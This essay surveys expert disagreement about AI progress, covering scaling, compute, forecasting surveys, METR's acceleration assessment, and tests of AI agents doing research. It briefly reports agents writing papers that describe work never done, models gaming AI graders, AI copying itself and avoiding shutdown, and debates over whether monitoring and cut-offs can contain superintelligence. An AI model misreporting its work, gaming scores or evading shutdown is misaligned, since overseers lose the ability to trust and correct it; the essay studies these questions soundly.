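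The experts who accept these figures still disagree about how much credit pretraining deserves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that pretraining scores miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Some figures from this reply appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary:

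| Model | Pretraining error (log-perplexity) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable. This is strong evidence against judging a finished model by its pretraining alone. Pachocki could still be right, because reinforcement learning might have drawn out abilities that GPT-4o already had in some form. A better test would be to give a much weaker base model the same reinforcement learning. If it came nowhere near o1, pretraining would have limited what reinforcement learning could achieve.

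Reinforcement learning may not keep delivering such rapid gains. It used only a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024, so companies could expand it very quickly. It now uses more than half, according to 80,000 Hours, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist finds that the speed of OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes, it may have given each company a one-time increase in pace.

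### Is it algorithms or computing power?

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of models' capabilities in recent years. This looks like a change of heart, because Kaplan co-wrote one of the best-known early papers on scaling laws in 2020. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some of the most capable models in the world. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally guessed too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, though a reply there points out that the claim is only about "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may have used more.

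Kaplan's statement conflicts with the claim that recent models are better mainly because their training runs were bigger, but not with the broad thesis, which assumes algorithmic improvement. Sceptics could therefore quote it to argue that computing power isn't enough, and enthusiasts to argue that progress doesn't have to wait for bigger data centres.

Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is not a contradiction, because companies use computing power for much more than the final training run, including serving customers and running the experiments that show researchers which of their ideas work. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

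Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

In this model, a company that kept the same staff and quadrupled its computing power for experiments would make algorithmic progress about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents are rough, but if the model is even approximately right, some of the progress Kaplan credits to algorithms came from the computing power used to develop them.

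Some algorithms help more as models grow, which also makes it hard to divide the credit for progress between algorithms and scale. An earlier estimate was that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed key innovations from small models to measure how much each had helped, and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

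Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports a comparison between the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was about six times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ calculations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to about 91 times at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017. Researchers needed both the new design and larger training runs to get from six to 91, so they could reasonably credit the difference to either.

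Estimates of algorithms' share therefore depend partly on an accounting choice. *My picture of the present in AI* puts that share at perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic gains every few months. The scale of training changes little in that time, so this problem would be small in their own figures. If so, Kaplan's judgement may rest on better data than outsiders have, but Davidson still asks companies to publish that data.

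### What 76% of researchers doubted

The most quoted evidence that researchers distrust scaling is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research, and 76% of them thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

"Current AI approaches" could mean at least three things:

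- training larger language models on more text;
- doing more of everything that laboratories did in early 2025, including reinforcement learning;
- using neural networks in general, with ordinary improvements along the way.

AAAI interpreted the answers as doubt about "current machine learning paradigms", which suggests one of the wider readings. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that respondents doubted that scaling up large language models would work. TechSpot described scaling as adding computing power and data to current models. These two news descriptions are narrower than the original wording, and someone could easily think that the first approach on the list is unlikely to work and that the third is likely to.

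What counts as "current" also changes quickly. The Decoder reports that the panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as OpenAI was releasing its first reasoning models. A method that seemed experimental to some respondents was standard a year later. The panel's makeup may also matter. According to van der Weij, 67% of respondents were academics and 19% came from companies. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics expected more obstacles than company researchers did.

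The survey question did not ask when AGI would arrive, though the result is often used as evidence that AGI is far off. One respondent in the 76% might think AGI needs a single new idea, which somebody will have by 2028, while another might think it needs ten, which will take a century. Someone who disagreed with both might think current approaches will be enough but that building the necessary data centres will take until 2060.

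The survey therefore supports Noam Brown's claim about further breakthroughs fairly well, but it is no help with the claim about 20 years.

### Where the best-known researchers stand

Several prominent critics of scaling think advanced AI will require new methods but still expect it soon. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that making current systems 100 times larger would not transform everything, but that he expected AI that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. Yann LeCun rejects today's large language models as a path to AGI, but 80,000 Hours quotes him as expecting it in "several years".

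In 2022 LeCun also made a much stronger claim about pretraining, that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months GPT-3.5 got this right some of the time, and GPT-4 later answered it easily. The prediction was wrong, but it was about only one of the four meanings of scaling, so its failure is weak evidence about whether language models can reach AGI.

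When o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024, François Chollet, who created the benchmarks, argued that nobody could have got that result by giving GPT-4 more computing power. Like Sara, he treated reasoning models as a departure from scaling, while many at the laboratories saw them as its next stage. According to Brown's post, Chollet forecast AGI in about five years.

The heads of the laboratories sound more confident, but they haven't all endorsed the same thesis:

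- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who shares LeCun's doubts about today's language models, said in June 2026 that AGI was "only a few years out now".
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January that "if the exponential continues", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July, "We are, like, in the singularity now."

Amodei's forecast depends on a trend continuing but doesn't specify what will drive it. LeCun could accept that conditional forecast and reply that the trend will continue only if researchers replace today's models. Altman's remark is too vague to conflict with either position.

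The clearest conflict between these people is about what to work on. A company that expects today's methods to suffice should put most of its money into using and refining them. LeCun wants researchers to put more of their money into systems that learn how the physical world behaves, partly by watching video. Comparing only their dates would miss this difference, because LeCun's "several years" and Hassabis's "few years" are almost the same.

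### Do the missing abilities need a new approach?

The AAAI panel listed several abilities that AI lacked in early 2025. According to The Decoder, systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, and had no structured memory of past events. They were also weak at reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world.

Researchers have made progress on some of these problems without abandoning their methods. Before 2024, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete doubled about every seven months, and 80,000 Hours reports that it now doubles every four. A system that couldn't plan at all could hardly complete a task that takes a skilled person days. However, a computer can check the results of these tasks, so they suit reinforcement learning.

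Experts still disagree about whether the method will work as well in areas like business strategy, where nobody can easily check the answer. It is encouraging that o1 got better at legal reasoning, apparently without special training in it, and that AI models can grade work that is easier to judge than to produce. But a model that learns from an AI grader may learn to get high scores without doing better work, and it can take years to see that a strategy is bad.

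Continual learning is the hardest case to settle. Developers normally fix a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. Suppose that a company uses such a model as a bookkeeper, and a colleague explains that one client always sends invoices in the wrong currency. A human bookkeeper would remember this, and after a year would also have a feel for the accounts that is hard to put into words. The model can acquire such knowledge in three ways:

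1. It can write notes and reread them. This works with today's models.
2. Its developer can train it again every few months on records of its work. This uses familiar methods, but new training can damage old abilities, and clients may not want to share their records.
3. Its weights can change while it works. Nobody has yet made this reliable in a large, widely used model, and it may require a different design.

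People who hold the broad thesis can expect the first two to be enough, especially as models get better at handling long notes. Their critics can reply that notes store facts much better than skills. Nobody learns to play the violin just by reading a hundred pages about it, and much of what an experienced bookkeeper knows may be just as hard to learn from notes.

The two sides could easily end up in another verbal dispute over whether frequent retraining counts as a "new approach". They would do better to give an AI and a capable new employee the same job for a year and measure how much each improves between the first month and the twelfth. If notes and retraining are enough, the AI should eventually improve as much as the employee without any change to its basic design. If they aren't, it should keep falling behind at whatever the employee learns through practice, even with excellent notes.

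## Which disagreements remain when the definitions are fixed?

People who agree on what they mean by "AGI" and "scaling" can still expect very different futures. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI, gave them precise questions, and asked them to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. By the end, the participants understood one another well, but their views had hardly changed.

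### Two groups who agreed about powerful AI

The institute called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work on a question together. Nine superforecasters and two AI experts formed the sceptical group. The organisers found the concerned group's 11 experts through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups can't show how far apart experts usually are.

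Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year.

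| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The concerned group and the sceptics both thought it very likely this century, yet the concerned group's final estimate of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity was more than 160 times the sceptics'. A misunderstanding about what AGI means can't explain that difference.

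Definitions may still explain some of the other gaps. People asked what will happen "by 2100" may have very different dates in mind for powerful AI. The question about AI displacing humans was also vague. One reader of the institute's post asked whether it covered a world in which people choose to follow AI advisers that serve them well. Two people could expect the same events but disagree about whether that counts, and so give different dates. But this is unlikely to explain a gap of 405 years.

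The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so poor communication doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. Even the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. In the institute's example of a good crux, a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower that estimate to 6.2%. If the event didn't happen, the estimate would rise to 29.7%. Weighted by probability, the two estimates must average 25%, but either outcome would change the person's mind.

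The most useful question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without one. Even so, the institute expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

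Near-term economic effects and most milestones in AI's abilities were poor cruxes, so a few more years of watching AI are less likely to settle the argument about danger. The two groups also tended to care about different evidence. Concerned participants wanted to know how alignment research would go, while sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies or catch an AI seeking power.

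Over 1,000 years the groups were much closer, at 30% and 40%. That question also covered more harms, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, so we can't tell how much of the extra agreement came from the longer period and how much from the added harms. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. Several sceptics did not think of themselves as relaxed about AI, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

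The institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to assumptions that go beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of human beings led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both observations are true, but the two groups disagreed about which was the better guide to AI.

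### Do high scores predict useful work?

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* groups agreed in a joint essay that AI will soon beat people on most existing benchmarks, but they disagree about what else it will then be able to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the tests that are easiest to score to resemble professional work the least. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the assumptions behind their view, repeats their example of a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. If developers can find such faults only once a system is in use, progress has to wait for each version to be used. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after a few hours of playing against itself, whereas self-driving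 cars have needed two decades of road trials.

People who put more trust in benchmarks can point to mathematics. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. Models won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. Anyone who concluded in 2025 that models were still far from doing research, on the reasonable grounds that competition problems are nothing like research, would have been badly wrong.

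Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested AI agents on science that has no such check. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper and the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. This standard is strict, and a competent scientist might also miss it. But 114 of the papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

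The two sides disagree less about AI's ability to do ordinary jobs than about its ability to do research. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says today's models can't simply automate office work, because they lack basic learning abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree. Patel's forecast depends on AI research being more like mathematics than like an office job.

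### Will automated AI research speed progress up sharply?

Soon after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. The two organizations measured progress in "effective compute", which multiplies growth in computing power by the gains from better methods. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

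The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When forecasters were asked to suppose that AI was outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. The experts' median barely rose, which is odd because such an AI ought to make acceleration more likely, but METR warns that medians from eight people are fragile. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at research tasks that take a day, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

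Superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about how acceleration would affect the world. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

Some of this gap may come from different definitions. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on whether it meant that, so the two groups were partly imagining different scenarios. But superforecasters also doubted that AGI would cause such events, citing physical barriers and human intervention.

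By late 2026 there was evidence of a real acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and they mostly concern well-defined tasks. Outsiders can't properly check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

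A doubling sounds modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve because of extra computing power and better methods. Suppose that each used to contribute half. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra's own range is two to three times.
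2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, making the search three times as fast takes nine times the labour, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra's range becomes four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much.

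Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold boost, which is close. If better models keep increasing the boost, progress will speed up again, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year.

Thomas Kwa, also of METR, discusses a case in which the boost would reach a limit. If coding takes half of a research team's time, and no amount of code can make up for a shortage of the other work, then the team can at most double its output, even if AI makes coding instantaneous. Cotra's second step makes the more optimistic assumption that plentiful labour can partly make up for scarce experiments. Neither assumption is obviously right, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion depends on which is closer to the truth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent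 further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

### What happened when AI agents shadowed researchers

The METR pilot suggested that open-ended research was the main ability to track. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished AI paper, so it could not look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's attempt.

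They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed in character. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, working through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model run experiments and delegate tasks. It had six days for each paper, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for experiments.

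The authors gave the first attempt 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, one of the graders, wrote, "The experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand." Viet Nguyen objected that the agent had tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, fixing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. Nine of the 11 co-authors who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The same group's median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance.

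The agents failed at deciding what was worth doing. In the persona study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, on small or artificial datasets, and dropped the ideas that failed these weak tests. The AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the problems human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. Both left more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

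A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same failures. Still, two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the attempts. Kapoor and Narayanan helped design and run the study, and its result fits their view that self-improving AI is a long way off. They and their colleagues published the reviews and most of the records, so others can check their judgement. The models have also dated quickly, as Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 by the end of September.

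Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on this kind of research. Patel thinks very little does. In his view, AI companies mostly want to know which training recipe works best and don't need a theory of why. An agent that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore speed up AI research a great deal, even if it couldn't write a good conference paper.

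Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's warning that there is little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" in mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. He could therefore fully accept the result of the shadow evaluations and keep his forecast. To change his mind, someone would have to show that, without new questions, the search for better recipes will soon stop finding them.

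### How fast is the economy adopting AI?

Experts still disagree about AI adoption, even though much of it has already happened. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a debate in which each side grows more certain as more data comes in.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption is slow because access to a tool doesn't necessarily change how people work. Almost a year after ChatGPT offered its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Surveys found that most American doctors used AI, but the surveys counted software that types up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Institutions can be even slower to change. Air traffic control runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the problems with the delay are obvious.

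Those figures are from 2025 or earlier. The case for fast adoption uses revenue, which shows that customers value a product enough to pay for it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in 2026. If barriers to adoption were as strong as Narayanan and Kapoor think, growth should probably have slowed as early adopters ran out. *Lab vs. Life* adds that AI might adapt to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced companies to reorganise the job, and that new firms built around AI could drive out firms that adopt it slowly.

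But revenue can rise quickly without most workplaces changing if a few customers spend heavily. Software companies that run coding agents all day could produce much of Todd's growth while hospitals and courts work as before. To settle how fast adoption has been, the two sides would need to agree on a measure, such as the share of working hours that AI saves in each industry. They could then argue about whether future AI will speed adoption up.

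Forecasters can also agree about the numbers for opposite reasons. In late 2025 LEAP asked about very large data centres, whose combined capacity was 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and superforecasters expected 86. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in their written explanations, some panelists attributed the building boom and the high value of AI companies to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to bring in large revenues without companies needing more staff, so the two groups would give an investor very different advice despite having the same forecast for 2030.

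### How dangerous would advanced AI be?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Engineers already limit what dangerous machines can do, regardless of how the machines work internally. They can give an AI only the access its job requires, monitor it, build in automatic cut-offs, and use simpler, more trusted systems to oversee it. Companies have a reason to do this, since customers don't want software that gets out of control.

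People who expect superintelligence soon doubt that such measures would hold against a system much cleverer than its guards. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if there is no slowdown. If companies move as fast as they can, he sees a 50% chance of disaster, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

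These arguments are about systems of different strength. Cut-offs and restricted access might contain an AI that is somewhat better than people at most jobs but fail to contain one that is far better at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence of that kind either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so they see no need to plan for containing it. Their confidence and Christiano's worry may depend partly on whether they think such a system is possible.

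Experts agree more easily about the danger from a particular model. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its models of July 2026 to be low. After seeing a private version of the company's report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so the two disagreed about how close the danger was.

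### Is there a middle ground?

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a mixture of their view and *AI 2027* may contradict itself. They have a point, because someone who believes that AI can redesign itself past every obstacle can't also believe that the main obstacles are laws and habits that no redesign of AI can change.

The two sides disagree about which questions matter. The *AI 2027* team kept asking what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045 according to Narayanan and Kapoor, who declined to say because they think detailed scenarios so far ahead make sense only to people who already hold the other view. Scott Alexander, a member of the team, was surprised that they had so little to say about AI improving itself, which he regards as central. They replied that if the real bottlenecks are elsewhere, self-improvement matters little. But they concede in a footnote that they are more likely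 to be wrong if AI does achieve it, so their view depends partly on that question too.

Their argument shows that some mixtures are incoherent, but it doesn't rule out all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a person can accept one without the other. Someone could therefore expect offices to change slowly and still worry about losing control of an AI inside a laboratory. A minister could also consistently give each account a 50% chance of being right without believing a blend of the two.

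Agreement about the near term is still useful to that minister, because governments can adopt the policies that both sides backed in the joint essay, such as independent audits, before the disagreement about 2035 is resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than agreement in beliefs. They point out that even the easy measures will be hard to carry out, and that if governments can't manage those, they have little hope of managing the radical ones.

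### Erdil and Kokotajlo on the next three years

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who used to help run Epoch AI, holds a position well within the supposed gap between experts. He appeared with Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* on Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026). Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on more than he had thought.

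Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed most about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Neither was using his own definition of AGI. Erdil attributed the difference to their views on the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep improving itself for a long time on a fixed stock of computer chips and real-world data. Each generation would use the same resources more efficiently, until ten years of progress took perhaps six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this to make it likely within three years. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

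Events before 2029 will not fully settle which of them is the better forecaster. Suppose an onlooker trusts them equally today and treats Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%. If the explosion happens, the onlooker should favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1, because he gave it 50% and Erdil gave it 20%. If it doesn't happen, the onlooker should favour Erdil by 1.6 to 1, because Erdil gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 50%.

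Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, in April 2025, he expected AGI to take about three more decades. He may not mean the same thing by AGI and full automation, so the two dates don't show exactly how far he has moved, but he has clearly moved towards Kokotajlo.

The two men agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that even the lower one calls for a serious plan. They thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it may one day need a treaty with it. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's AIs are mostly pleasant.

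Their predictions for 2027 are easier to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and can control a robot that folds laundry about as fast as a person.

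## Does public debate exaggerate the division among experts, and why?

To show that public debate exaggerates the division among AI experts, researchers would have to measure both how divided the experts are and how divided people think they are. Surveys such as LEAP measure the experts' division, but measurements of how people perceive it are hard to find.

Pollsters often ask the public about AI, but not about whether experts agree. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults about AI's risks and benefits, whether creating it is wrong, and whether chatbots make things up, but apparently not about expert agreement. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that Americans view AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general. That finding measures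 trust, and because people can distrust scientists they believe agree, it doesn't show whether Americans think AI scientists are divided.

The closest thing to direct evidence is two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). Messages about a scientific consensus made people think that scientists agreed more, which increased their support for AI research. So a mistaken belief that experts are divided could affect policy, but the experiments don't show that people believe this.

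Studies of news coverage give mixed support to the idea that public debate exaggerates the division among experts. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, analysed Swiss, German, British and American newspapers from late 2020 to late 2022 and found mostly favourable positions on AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes coverage as industry-led and generally positive. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found a cautious tone in three leading US dailies, which wrote more about everyday uses than about speculative futures. Neither kind of coverage presents experts as two opposed camps, but an article's tone doesn't show how divided its readers think the experts are.

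### What researchers guessed about their colleagues

The best test of misperception is a survey of specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the survey, which ran in May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, with no neutral option. They then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, by choosing one of five ranges, such as 0–20%.

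Of the 480 people who finished the survey, Michael and colleagues analysed the answers of the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues. Those 327 were about 5% of everyone who met that criterion.

The largest error was in guessing how many would agree that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. The average guess was 47%, but only 17% agreed.

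The last two columns of the table show a rough measure of division based on these shares, the chance that two respondents picked at random would be on opposite sides. If a share *p* agrees, that chance is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). For the scaling statement it was 2 × 0.17 × 0.83, or 28%. If the average guess had been right, the chance would have been 50%, the highest value possible.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess | Chance that two respondents disagree | The same, if the guess were right |
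|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% | 28% | 50% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | 21% | 46% |
| The field should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% | 30% | 50% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% | 40% | 49% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% | 50% | 50% |

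On the first four statements, researchers agreed more than they had guessed on average. Noam Brown's claim about public debate would predict this pattern, which appeared among people who read one another's papers and met at the same conferences. More confident respondents didn't guess more accurately. Those who were completely confident were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, and those who were slightly confident by 18.5.

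However, respondents guessed well how divided their colleagues were about AGI. Fifty-eight percent agreed that it should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% that recent work on large models was a significant step towards it. So the survey shows that researchers misperceived their colleagues' views on methods, but not on AGI, the subject that dominates public argument.

The average guesses are also ambiguous. If half of the respondents had guessed 10% and the other half 90%, the average would be 50%, even though all of them expected their colleagues to be nearly unanimous. Guesses about the scaling statement did vary a lot, so some of the apparent belief in a divided field may have been uncertainty about which view most colleagues held.

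The respondents were not a random sample. Nearly three-quarters were academics, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. If people who believed in scaling didn't answer because they were too busy working at companies, the guesses were more accurate than they look.

Michael and colleagues ran the survey months before ChatGPT's release, so its results are dated, and a repeat that covers AI progress is hard to find. The closest successor is about consciousness. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when AI would have subjective experience, and how they thought both groups would answer. Respondents tended to guess earlier dates than the actual medians, though each group predicted its own answers accurately when asked for a year. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad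 also asked specialists to predict their peers' answers about conscious computers, but only 18 of the 67 were experts in AI research or policy.

Guessing a median is also different from guessing how divided people are, because someone could guess the median date exactly and still imagine that everyone else is at one extreme or the other.

### How opponents misjudge each other

Psychologists call it false polarisation when people think two sides are further apart than they are. In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal*, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues (1995) tested for this using a real case, the 1986 death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man hit by a car as he fled from a group of white men in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York City. A court convicted some of the pursuers, but many details stayed in dispute, so people could interpret the events differently.

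The researchers recruited 23 liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral students at Stanford University. All read the same one-page summary of the case and rated how true 14 statements about it were. Six statements reflected badly on the pursuers, six on Griffith, and two on neither. The students also predicted the average ratings that the liberals and the conservatives in the study would give.

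Robinson and colleagues converted the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 was as hostile as possible to the pursuers and 0 as hostile as possible to Griffith:

| | Liberals' average | Conservatives' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| As liberals predicted | 69 | 32 | 37 |
| As conservatives predicted | 73 | 37 | 36 |
| As neutral students predicted | 74 | 33 | 41 |

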